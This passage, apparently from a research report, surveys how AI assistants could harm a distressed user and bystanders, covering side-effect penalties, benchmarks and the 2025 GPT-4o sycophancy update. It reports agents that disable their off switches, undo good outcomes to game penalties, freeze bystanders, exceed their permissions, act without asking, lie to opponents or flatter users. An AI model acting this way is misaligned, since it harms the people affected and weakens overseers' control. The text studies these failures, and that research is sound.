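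Another problem arises when there are more than two options. In *Counterfactual Harm*, Sawant and Stensrud (2025) imagine three ways to handle latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet made the patient ill.

- **No treatment:** one patient in six dies, and the rest stay infected.
- **Strong antibiotics:** half are cured with side effects, and half develop a highly drug-resistant infection.
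- **Weak antibiotics:** one in six is cured without side effects, and the rest develop a less resistant infection.

Compared with no treatment, strong antibiotics help at least as many patients as they harm. Switching from strong antibiotics to weak ones also helps at least as many patients as it harms. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. A doctor who changed treatment whenever a new one helped at least as many people as it harmed could end up with a treatment that is worse than none.

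This is a good objection to counting patients, which gives saving one from death no more weight than sparing another some nausea. It doesn't defeat the formula of Richens and colleagues, which measures how much better or worse off each person is. As long as the default stays the same, the formula gives every option a single score, so it can't rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. If each new treatment becomes the default for judging the next, the formula no longer rules out such a cycle.

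None of this settles how large $\lambda$ should be. A person who is ill suffers just as much whether a helper caused the illness or failed to prevent it, which is a reason for a compassionate helper to keep $\lambda$ small. But people also need to be able to trust a helper not to make them worse, especially when they didn't ask for its help. Where possible, the assistant should leave the choice to the man. He may gladly accept a one-in-ten risk of feeling worse for a better chance of sleeping through the night. To decide, he needs to know about the risk and how uncertain it is, since a trial may have shown only that it lies between zero and three in ten.

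## How can an AI system keep track of its side effects?

The man who lost his job can accept a risk to himself, but not on his wife's behalf. Suppose developers reward an assistant only for how calm he is at midnight. It might advise him to leave the bank's letter unopened, talk him out of an interview that frightens him, or keep him chatting while his wife waits to speak to him. Each could raise its score while worsening his debts, his job prospects or his marriage. Such harms are side effects, meaning effects outside the assistant's goal. The goal is kind, but it covers only his calm, so the assistant has no reason to avoid them.

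Developers would miss some bad effects if they tried to penalize each one separately, so researchers have looked for a general penalty instead. Most work with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, and test their ideas in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms made of squares.

### Penalising lost options

Some earlier methods penalised an agent for doing anything that stopped it from returning to its starting point. Under such a rule, breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a penalty that grows with the damage. They subtract it from the reward $r$ for the task:

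$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state of the world after the agent's action $a_t$, $s'_{t+1}$ is a baseline state to compare it with, $d$ measures the difference and $\beta$ sets how much it matters. Their measure, *relative reachability*, compares the current state $c$ with the baseline state $b$ across all $N$ possible states $y$:

$$d(c;b)=\frac1N\sum_{y}\max\{0,\;R(b;y)-R(c;y)\}$$

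$R(x;y)$ is how easily the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$. It is 1 if the agent is already there and 0 if it can never get there. The formula averages the loss of reachability over all possible states, so the penalty is larger for breaking a hundred vases than for breaking one.

In one test, the agent had to push a box out of its way, and the shortest route left the box stuck in a corner. The agent took that route with the older kind of penalty, but with relative reachability it took a longer one that left the box movable.

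Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, used goals instead of states. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the agent some extra goals and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

$R(s,a)$ is the reward for the task, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most reward the agent could expect on extra goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing. In an invented example, the agent could expect rewards of 10, 6 and 4 on three extra goals if it does nothing, and 10, 2 and 5 if it acts. The sizes of the changes add up to 5, which is a quarter of the do-nothing total of 20. Multiplying that quarter by $\lambda$, which Turner and colleagues set to 0.67 by default, gives a penalty of about 0.17 points.

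The extra goals were chosen at random, and as few as five could be enough to make the agent careful. This works because many goals depend on the same things. Spilled paint gets in the way of every goal that needs a clean floor, and losing the man's savings would get in the way of almost any plan he might make.

The formula also penalises gains, such as the rise from 4 to 5. This matters because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue nearly any goal. In a test, an agent penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while one penalised for both gains and losses did not. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising every change also makes it harder for an agent to bring about good ones.

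### Compared with what?

Both methods need a baseline, and each of the three usual choices can give the agent a bad incentive. Suppose the assistant can manage the household's accounts and earns 10 points for renewing the man's home insurance, which is about to lapse.

The *starting state* is the world as it was when the assistant began its task. But the world also changes without the assistant. If the man's wife is selling a car they no longer need, the sale would move the household away from its starting state, so the assistant has a reason to obstruct her. Krakovna and colleagues produced this behaviour in a gridworld sushi restaurant, where the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it.

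The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would have been if the assistant had never acted. The assistant now loses no points for the car sale, since it would have happened anyway. But the insurance would also have lapsed. Suppose that, over 30 days, the assistant loses a point for each day on which the man's cover differs from this baseline. The *stepwise* baseline instead compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. Suppose that under this baseline the assistant loses a point for each action that changes his cover.

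| What the assistant does | Score with inaction baseline | Score with stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Never renews | 0 | 0 |
| Renews and keeps the policy | 10 − 30 = −20 | 10 − 1 = 9 |
| Renews, then cancels the next day | 10 − 1 = 9 | 10 − 2 = 8 |

Under the inaction baseline, the best plan is to insure him, collect the reward and cancel the policy. Researchers call this *offsetting*. In the gridworld version, an agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt and then put it back to be smashed.

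The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting but handles delayed effects badly. Suppose the assistant signs the man up for a job site whose free trial becomes a paid subscription after a month. From then on, doing nothing leads to the charge, so the charge is part of the baseline and the assistant isn't penalized for letting it happen. A designer can make the assistant look ahead and penalize it for the charge when it signs him up. But that penalty applies whether or not the assistant cancels later, so it still has no reason to cancel.

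*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with the example of an agent that leaves a door open on its way to the shop, so that the wind knocks over a vase. The paper recommends comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing from the start of the task. This would give the assistant a reason to cancel the subscription, but it could also give it a reason to cancel the insurance. In the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes the problem as a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and avoiding offsetting. The assistant can't tell from the comparison alone whether an effect is a charge it should undo or a rescue it should leave in place. It also needs to know which is good for the man.

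Doing nothing can also be a dangerous default. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that a self-driving car that does nothing on a winding road will crash, so spilling coffee in the car would carry no penalty when compared with doing nothing. Similarly, an assistant that fell silent halfway through a conversation with a man in despair could seriously harm him, and a careless reply might look acceptable by comparison.

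### Counting effects on other people

The penalties above measure what the *agent* could still do. An assistant may be as able as ever to pursue its goals after the man's marriage has ended. Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, instead reward an agent for leaving others in a good position. When it finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives:

$$\alpha_1\,r_1(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_{V}P(V)\,V(s')$$

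The term $r_1$ is the agent's own reward, and $V(s')$ is how well someone else could do from state $s'$. The agent may not know who that will be or what they will want, so it averages over the possibilities. The discount $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less, and the "caring coefficients" $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ set the weight of the agent's own interests and other people's.

In a version of the method for agents working at the same time, two agents need the same key to build a box. If the first agent doesn't care about the second, it leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second can't finish and scores −123. Returning the key would lower the first agent's score by 1 point and raise the second's by 90, so the first returns it once $\alpha_2$, the weight it gives the second agent's score, is above 1/90. When $\alpha_2$ is above 1, the first agent lets the second go first, which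 lowers its own score by 8 points and raises the second's by 8. Since that doesn't change their combined score, a small $\alpha_2$ is enough to get nearly all the benefit in this example.

Caring a lot about one person can also burden someone else. In another example, an agent gives great weight to a neighbour who hates people walking through his garden. It gives up 50 points to build a fence, so a third agent has to take a longer route. An assistant devoted to the man could similarly burden his wife.

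The method assumes the agent already has a reasonable idea of what others value. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest it could learn this by observation, simulation or crowdsourcing, but did not try to work out how. They also acknowledge that one person's rewards may be on a different scale from another's.

In *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) let the agent estimate the other's situation by imagining that the two have swapped places. It learns to predict this value:

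$$y_{\text{emp}}=k\,y+(1-k)\,\gamma\max_a Q(s_{\text{swap}},a)$$

Here $y$ is the agent's estimate of its own prospects, $s_{\text{swap}}$ is the imagined state after the swap, and $k$ is the agent's selfishness. In a test of this method, a simulated robot and a cat could hurt each other. Less selfish robots hurt the cat less often, but they learned more slowly and did worse at surviving. The selfish robots had an easier time because they got rid of the cat, the only danger in the room.

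Putting oneself in another's place works only if the two want similar things. Bussmann and colleagues note that a robot may benefit from plugging itself into a wall, while a cat would not. An assistant has never owed rent or lost a job, so it has even less basis for imagining what someone in that position wants. *EMOTE* (2023), a later method, infers the other agent's rewards instead of assuming that they match its own. That helps, but because the man asks for reassurance every night, an assistant could wrongly infer that more of it would be good for him.

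### When one person's options cost another's

Another approach avoids guessing what people want by helping them keep their options open. Researchers measure those options as *empowerment*, the influence a person's actions have over what happens next:

$$E^H(s)=I(A_{0:H-1};\,S_H\mid S_0=s)$$

$I$ stands for mutual information, which here measures how much someone could learn about the state $H$ steps ahead by knowing the person's actions until then. A person in a locked room has more empowerment if she has the key, even if she never uses it. Yuqing Du and others found in 2020 that maximising a person's empowerment sometimes helped more than trying to infer the person's goal. This approach would suit the man, since nobody knows whether he most needs a new job or an end to his question.

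But he shares a home and a bank account. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025; first titled *When Empowerment Disempowers*) tests how such help affects a bystander. Yang and colleagues generated 400 small gridworlds, each with a user, a bystander and an assistant that could move boxes. The assistant learned either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help with it. They then compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been under an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of gridworlds in which the bystander had less empowerment than under the random assistant.

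| What the assistant could do | Maximising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody had trained the assistants to harm the bystander. Some blocked a passage or stood on the square the bystander was trying to reach. Assistants that inferred the user's goal froze the bystander whenever it came near the user, probably because the bystander's movements got in the way. Assistants that maximised empowerment had less reason to do this, because they calculated the user's options assuming that the bystander would move at random.

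The choice of baseline also affects these figures. In some layouts the bystander started off trapped in a corner, and the trained assistant left it there. An assistant moving boxes at random might have freed it, so the bystander counts as having lost empowerment, even though it would have lost nothing compared with having no assistant. The percentages therefore mix active harm with failure to help, although freezing and blocking clearly do take options away.

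Yang and colleagues also trained the assistant to maximise the user's and the bystander's empowerment together. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less reward. The man's household could face a similar trade-off. If the assistant keeps the couple's savings free so that he can retrain, his wife may be unable to cut her hours. The couple need to settle that between them, but the assistant can at least point out that the choice affects her.

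### Suffering is not the same as lost options

A night of anguish may leave a person with the same options in the morning, so a penalty for lost options would barely reflect it. Permanently deleting an old advert from an inbox does remove an option, though nobody would miss it. People are also sometimes better off with fewer options. A man who is afraid of what he might do at night may ask a friend to keep his pills, and an assistant trying to preserve his options would have a reason to discourage him.

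The penalties can also count against good effects. Finding the man a job would greatly change what is possible in his life, and attainable utility preservation penalises large changes in either direction. Raising $\lambda$ makes this worse. In the gridworld tests, an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never reached a goal if doing so ended the task. Penalising only losses would help, but the agent would still get no credit for relieving suffering. Krakovna and colleagues say in their 2020 paper that bad outcomes of the default course of action are not the agent's side effects, because the agent didn't cause them. This is a sensible way to stop an agent from interfering, but it also means that an assistant could ignore the man, however miserable he was, without having any side effects.

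The methods that count other people's rewards come closer to compassion. Bussmann and colleagues suggest that an agent could empathise only with others' negative rewards, or attend to whoever is worst off instead of the average. Either change could make suffering count for more, but the agent would still have to find out who is suffering and what would help.

All these methods also depend on predicting consequences. Krakovna and colleagues gave their 2018 agent a perfect simulator to work out what would happen if it did nothing. Turner and colleagues tested a version without one, which disabled its off switch because it missed the delayed effect of doing so. No perfect simulator exists for something like a marriage, and how well current AI models can predict such things is a separate question. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans,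 2021) surveys the field and finds early results promising but important problems unsolved.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) updates attainable utility preservation by letting designers replace the estimates $Q_i$ with any scoring function, which could in principle estimate people's distress. It also adjusts $\lambda$ as results come in, which gives a guarantee about the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. But the adjustment relies on someone noticing those outcomes, and the man's assistant never hears from his wife.

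### How often do language-model agents cause side effects?

Language models now act as agents that edit files, send emails and manage calendars, and several teams tested their side effects in 2026. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *VeriHarm-Bench*, gave four coding agents 150 harmless requests. One request was for a script that would add the contents of one file to another, without adding them twice if it ran again. An agent prevented the duplication by emptying the source file, which the user had not asked it to change.

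The agents completed 95.1 per cent of the tasks, but only 37.0 per cent without causing the damage the researchers were checking for. Even the best agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so on only 44.7 per cent. These are not the rates to expect in everyday use, because Chen and colleagues reworded ordinary tasks until a weaker model completed them and did damage, then kept the best examples. The results show that stronger models often make the same mistakes, and that a user who checks only whether the job is done would miss them.

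*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives a better idea of ordinary office work, though its tasks also contain deliberate traps. It tested 11 models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and counted any change the user had not authorised. Models made such changes in 15.2 per cent of runs, with rates ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent for Qwen 3.5 Plus. The rate was about twice as high when records were linked, for example when a customer's email related to a ticket in another system.

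Ambiguous requests caused the most problems. If a user asked a model to forward Alice's email and two emails matched, the model should have asked which one to forward. Models acted without asking in 38.8 per cent of such cases, although they had been instructed to ask. The paper also reports unauthorised changes in 12.8 per cent of successful runs, but it counts every ambiguous task as successful whatever the model does. Without those tasks, the figure is 4.1 per cent.

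Agents also seem to rely heavily on being told what they are allowed to do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the prompt stated this. Claude Code overstepped in none of the tasks when the prompt stated it and in 17.1 per cent when it did not. According to a review, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the same study found far less overstepping with OpenHands, an agent that asks before continuing. *SNARE* (2026) found overstepping in 19.51 per cent of its tasks, but it searched for situations likely to provoke overstepping.

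Stating limits clearly and having the agent ask questions are therefore easy safeguards. But the man can't list in advance everything he wants an assistant to leave alone, and he is unlikely to try at eleven at night.

Some side effects fall on other users. *ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests 17 models on 268 cases in which an agent needs something that another task is already using, such as memory on a shared computer. The agent can report the conflict or shut down the other task to finish its own. This is a closer test of harm to bystanders than the gridworlds, because the agents work with real software.

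These tests check for changes that a program can detect, such as an emptied file or an email to the wrong person. An assistant that only talks to the man could reassure him every night until he stopped confiding in his wife, and none of these tests would detect it.

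## How well do current AI models understand cause and effect in human lives?

An assistant can avoid damaging the man's marriage only if it can predict how its replies will affect the marriage. Two mathematical results describe what an agent must have learned if it makes good decisions in many situations. We need experiments to find out whether today's language models have learned this about human lives.

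### What must a capable agent have learned?

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) studies agents that must keep making good decisions when conditions change. It measures an agent by its *regret*, which is how far its decisions fall short of the best possible ones on average. Each change in conditions is an intervention, such as a factory closure. The agent knows what has changed but gets no chance to practise under the new conditions.

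"Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models" proves that, in almost all problems of the kind it covers, an agent that chooses optimally under a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of everything that affects its goal, including causes it can't observe. If the agent's choices are slightly worse than optimal, an approximate causal model can still be recovered from them, though it may miss some weak causal links.

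The proof works by recovering the model from the agent's decisions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory has closed and an AI adviser must decide whether to refer the former workers to a debt service. It can't see who is in debt. A referral does 3 units of good for a worker in debt and 1 unit of harm to anyone else. If a share $p$ of the workers are in debt, the average value of a referral is $3p-(1-p)$, or $4p-1$. Now suppose a charity picks a share $q$ of the workers at random and clears any debts they have. An adviser with no regret should keep referring people as long as:

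$$(1-q)(4p-1) > q$$

If the adviser stops when $q$ reaches one half, $p$ must also be one half. So someone who had never seen the workers' accounts could work out from the adviser's decisions how many were in debt after the closure. Repeating this with other changes reveals the rest of the causal model.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a related result for agents that pursue goals with several steps. By a world model they mean the probability $P$ of each possible next state of the world, given its present state and the agent's action. They show how to extract an estimate $\hat P$ from the agent's choices, with an error that is never larger than this:

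$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and $\delta$ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and the event has a probability of 0.5, the error is at most 0.11 for an agent that can handle 51 steps and 0.05 for one that can handle 201. Agents that succeed at longer tasks must therefore have more accurate world models.

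Rare events are an exception. If an event has a probability of 0.01, the 51-step agent's error can be as large as 0.02, so the agent may not have learned that the event can happen. An assistant could succeed at most of its tasks without learning which replies make a suicide slightly more likely.

Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent optimizing only for the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any of these probabilities. This is concerning if developers train an assistant only on whether people like each reply.

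Neither theorem shows that an existing chatbot understands human distress. Both assume an agent that already performs well, and nobody has shown that a language model reliably relieves distress across many people and changing circumstances. A language model that is excellent at programming, and so contains a good model of how software behaves, may still have a poor model of grief.

The 2024 theorem also covers only decisions that don't change the situation they concern, such as a doctor's estimate of a patient's risk. A reply to the man changes how he feels, so it falls outside the theorem, although Richens and Everitt expect the result can be extended. The 2025 theorem allows actions to change the world, but it assumes that the agent can see the world's complete state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) considers agents that see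 only part of it, as an assistant does when it reads one man's messages. The 2025 theorem proves that the agent's behaviour contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

### Good predictions without the mechanism

A model can predict one kind of thing very well without having learned the mechanism behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of neural network used in language models, on simulated planets orbiting their suns. It learned to predict the planets' positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data.

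The researchers then gave the model a little more training, this time to predict the force on each planet. A model that had learned Newton's laws should have needed only a few examples, but this one predicted the forces badly. Its predictions implied a nonsensical law of gravity that differed from one set of solar systems to another.

The general test, which Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, checks whether a model treats two inputs alike when they come from the same underlying state and differently when they do not. A helper needs both abilities. A man who writes "I keep going over it" may have the same problem as one who writes "my head won't shut up", while two men who both ask whether they were to blame may have different problems.

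The experiment is a good reason not to infer understanding from accurate predictions alone. It doesn't show that large language models fail to learn mechanisms, because the orbit model was trained only on coordinates, whereas a chatbot is also trained on physics textbooks.

Researchers also test language models with written questions about causation. CLadder, published in 2023, contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions. Each describes a causal graph and some probabilities in words, and the model has to determine, for example, whether an intervention would make an outcome more likely. The invented record of reassurance, rejection letters and sleep would make a typical question. GPT-4 got about 62 per cent right, and about 70 per cent when the researchers took it through a fixed series of steps.

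Corr2Cause, from the same year, tests whether models can tell if a causal claim follows from a list of which variables are correlated. Seventeen models did little better than chance. Extra training raised their scores, but most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

These scores are three years old, and current models probably do much better because they can reason at length before answering. But even a perfect score would not show that a model could help the man, because the questions list the variables that matter, while an assistant would have to think of the rejection letters itself.

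### Do models use what they know about people's beliefs?

People act on what they believe, even when it is false. Psychologists call the ability to work out what others believe, want and feel *theory of mind*. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, tested whether language models use this ability to predict behaviour. They had language models generate 3,600 two-sentence stories and kept the 1,147 that all three human reviewers approved. In one story, a can of crisps has gone mouldy, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The models answered three questions about each story:

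- **Knowledge:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
- **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould? (She will pay.)
- **Judgement:** She paid. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

A later version of the paper includes GPT-5. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the 21 models. Guessing would score 50.

| Model | Knowledge | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
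| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

The models nearly always identified what the character didn't know, but then often predicted her behaviour as if she knew it. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even after reasoning step by step, GPT-4o predicted that the neighbour would keep away and call animal control.

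The judgement scores are harder to interpret, because an answer that Mary's purchase is unreasonable may mean only that buying mouldy crisps is a bad idea. The behaviour question doesn't have this ambiguity, so it gives better evidence of a gap.

Models did much better when reminded of their own answers about what the character knew. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9 per cent on behaviour and 84.1 per cent on judgement. It had the relevant knowledge but often didn't apply it unprompted. A designer could therefore have an assistant write down what a person believes before it predicts how they will take a reply.

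*DialToM* (2026) notes that another benchmark, RecToM, found a similar gap between inferring mental states and predicting behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) tested three fairly small open models. On the SimpleToM stories, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.4 per cent on knowledge questions and 28.9 per cent on behaviour questions. A reminder raised the behaviour score to 63.2 per cent, and adding a little training on related questions to the reminder raised it to 69.7 per cent.

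When Saxena and colleagues gave the same model worked examples instead, it got better at predicting behaviour but worse at judging it. On a test of how mental states change over time, the examples raised its score only from 19.7 to 32.6 per cent. A helper needs to follow such changes, since the man may be sure on Monday that he was to blame and doubt it by Friday. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2026) trained models to write short rules that connect what a person perceives, believes and does. This improved accuracy by 7.2 per cent over training them to reason freely.

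Larger and newer models do much better at acting on others' beliefs if they can reason first. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026) tested 28 models on this skill with a game. Players move objects between containers and enter and leave a room. At the end, one player has to name what is in a container, and a correct answer earns that player's team a point. The model can pass, or give up half a point to tell someone something or ask a question.

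When models had to act without reasoning first, those released before mid-2025 did no better than chance. Newer models were about as good as people at working out what other players knew, but they couldn't tell when they lacked information themselves and should ask for it. When they could reason first, the best models were nearly perfect at both. The human comparison group was only ten people, recruited through AI alignment channels, so it shows little more than that people can do the tasks.

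Models that didn't reason first also tended to tell the answer to a teammate who already had it. An assistant with the same habit might reassure the man when it should ask about the rent. But the models that reasoned sometimes lied to opponents without anyone suggesting it, so the ability to model beliefs can also be misused.

A more basic problem with tests of whether a model can identify the cause of an emotion is that they always include the cause in the description. EmoBench, a benchmark from 2024, describes a situation and asks what someone feels and why, and the models of that time did worse than the average person. But a man who can't sleep may not mention the cause in his messages to a model, and he may not know it. A good score shows that a model explains feelings as most readers would, and readers can be wrong about a real person.

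### Can models forecast what an intervention will do?

A randomised trial measures the effect of an intervention, so predicting its result tests causal knowledge about real people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models economists' registered plans for studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and had the models predict the effects without searching the web. The results came out after the models' training data ended.

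The table shows how well they predicted 862 effects from 21 papers released since May 2026. The error is the average squared difference between prediction and result, with effects measured in standard deviations.

| Forecast | Error |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
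| No effect | 0.0400 |

Half of GPT-6 Astra's predictions were within 0.053 standard deviations of the result. The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also good. Vivalt asked for a range that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained the result between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Predictions with wider ranges generally had larger errors. A helper could use such ranges to decide when to ask more questions before acting.

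An error of 0.053 is small by the standards of economics, but so are the effects of many efforts to relieve distress. Cash transfers, for example, improved mental health by about 0.07 standard deviations on average. A forecast off by 0.053 would put that effect at about 0.02 or 0.12, which could change a decision to fund the programme.

Vivalt's studies may also have been easier to forecast than most. She needed studies with detailed plans and results that matched them closely, and the models tended to do better with longer plans. Such a plan describes the people, the treatment and the outcome, which an assistant talking to the man has to find out.

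Earlier studies used simulated people. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 imitate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the 476 real ones, at least as well as human forecasters' predictions did. But a correlation can be high even if every prediction is double the true effect, and the version of the study published in 2026 reports that GPT-4 systematically overestimated the effects.

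Models have more trouble with effects that differ between people or situations. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) repeated 156 psychology experiments with three models in place of the participants. The models reproduced 73 to 81 per cent of the main effects, but only 46 to 63 per cent of the interactions, in which one factor changes the effect of another. A helper often needs to know about interactions. In one of the debriefing trials, for instance, debriefing seemed to harm people who had been very distressed and made no difference to the others.

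The accuracy of models' predictions also varies by subject. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78 per cent accuracy, but the predictions were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. Shame about losing a job depends heavily on social norms, so forecasts about it may be less accurate than the overall figure.

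A model can imitate people well without being able to predict what will change them. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from past experiments. In studies the models had not seen, the best model's simulated answers matched the spread of human answers 26 per cent better than before training.

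*Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) found that how well a model predicts people's answers can be a misleading guide to how well it predicts the effects of a treatment. In an international climate experiment, several models predicted people's answers with similar average errors, between 24 and 26 points out of 100. Yet models with similar errors on the answers could differ greatly in how accurately they predicted the treatments' effects, and reducing the error on answers sometimes increased the error on effects. A model can predict answers better by learning that older people answer differently from younger ones, without learning what would change anyone's mind.

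Schlegelmilch and Dome (2026), in *Snake Oil or Panacea?*, found that methods for predicting behaviour from written descriptions of experiments often relied on accidental patterns and sometimes reversed the true relationship under new conditions. The usual checks missed this. Richens and Everitt's theorem concerns agents that still do well when conditions change, so ordinary accuracy scores can't show that the theorem applies to a model.

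### Do language models lack causal understanding?

In their 2025 paper, Laukkonen and colleagues report other researchers' view that language models are statistical systems and not agents, so they have no causal understanding and no conception of what is true, and making them larger won't help. The paper presents active inference as a promising alternative.

The models of late 2026 predict the effects of interventions on real people, in studies they have not seen, much better than simple rules do, so the sceptical view is too strong for them. They may do this largely by drawing on similar trials in their training data, but that still uses causal knowledge, just as a doctor does when predicting how a new drug will work from trials of similar drugs. This method gives little guidance when nothing similar has been tried.

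The prediction about progress has not held up well either. In Vivalt's study, GPT-5.1 made larger errors than the newer models, and recent models passed tests of understanding other people's beliefs that older models failed. Developers changed both the training and the size of these models, so these results don't show that size alone caused the improvement.

The evidence suggests that current models know useful things about average effects but less about how effects differ between people, and that they don't always apply what they know. The forecasting studies tested only predictions about groups, but to calculate counterfactual harm, an assistant would have to estimate how a particular person would have fared without its help.

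### Why text can mislead about the causes of suffering

Language models learn largely from text, and much of what people write about distress records what they noticed, not what happened when someone intervened. For example, people may write online about how they sleep and whether they feel anxious, without reporting whether changing their sleep affected their anxiety.

| | Sleeps badly | Sleeps well |
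|---|---|---|
| Anxious | 40 | 10 |
| Not anxious | 10 | 40 |

Anxiety may be keeping people awake, or poor sleep may be making them anxious. In a hypothetical group of 100 people, 50 are anxious, but only one in five of the good sleepers is. If poor sleep causes the anxiety, curing everyone's insomnia would reduce the number of anxious people to 20. If anxiety causes the poor sleep, or a confounder such as debt causes both, the number would stay at 50. Another thousand posts describing people's sleep and anxiety would not show which explanation is right. As Richens and Everitt point out, working out the direction of cause and effect generally takes data from interventions or extra assumptions.

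Confounding can also make a treatment look harmful, as it did with reassurance and the man's sleep. A model might associate strong antidepressants with misery only because doctors prescribe them to people who are already very ill.

The text that language models learn from includes reports of trials and accounts of what happened when people tried something. This is probably one reason the models can forecast new trials as well as they do. It also suggests they will be least reliable where researchers have run few trials or have not published the results.

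People are often mistaken about the causes of their own behaviour. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose between four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and nearly all denied that position could have mattered. A model trained on their explanations would learn what people consider a good reason for choosing stockings, but not that position influenced the choice. Similarly, the man may write that he lies awake because he let his colleagues down, and never mention the coffee he drinks at nine every evening.

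Training a model on more text doesn't correct a mistake that most writers share. A model trained only on old European medical books would recommend bloodletting. Text also covers some people's lives much better than others'. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* notes that models tend to predict attitudes best in Western, English-speaking and richer countries. Models may therefore understand the worries of a British office worker better than those of an Indonesian farmer.

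Writing about distress also tends to stop before the long-term outcome is known. Someone posts on a forum late at night, a stranger comforts him, and he thanks them and logs off. The conversation looks like a success whether he sleeps well for the next month or asks the same question elsewhere the next night. A model trained only on what the men in the Cambridge-Somerville study said about the programme would probably have rated it a success.

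## What have chatbots done to the distress of the people who use them?

In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that had been trained partly on whether users liked its replies. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

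### The update that users liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's explanation for why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter users at the expense of truth or their interests. Late in training, a model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

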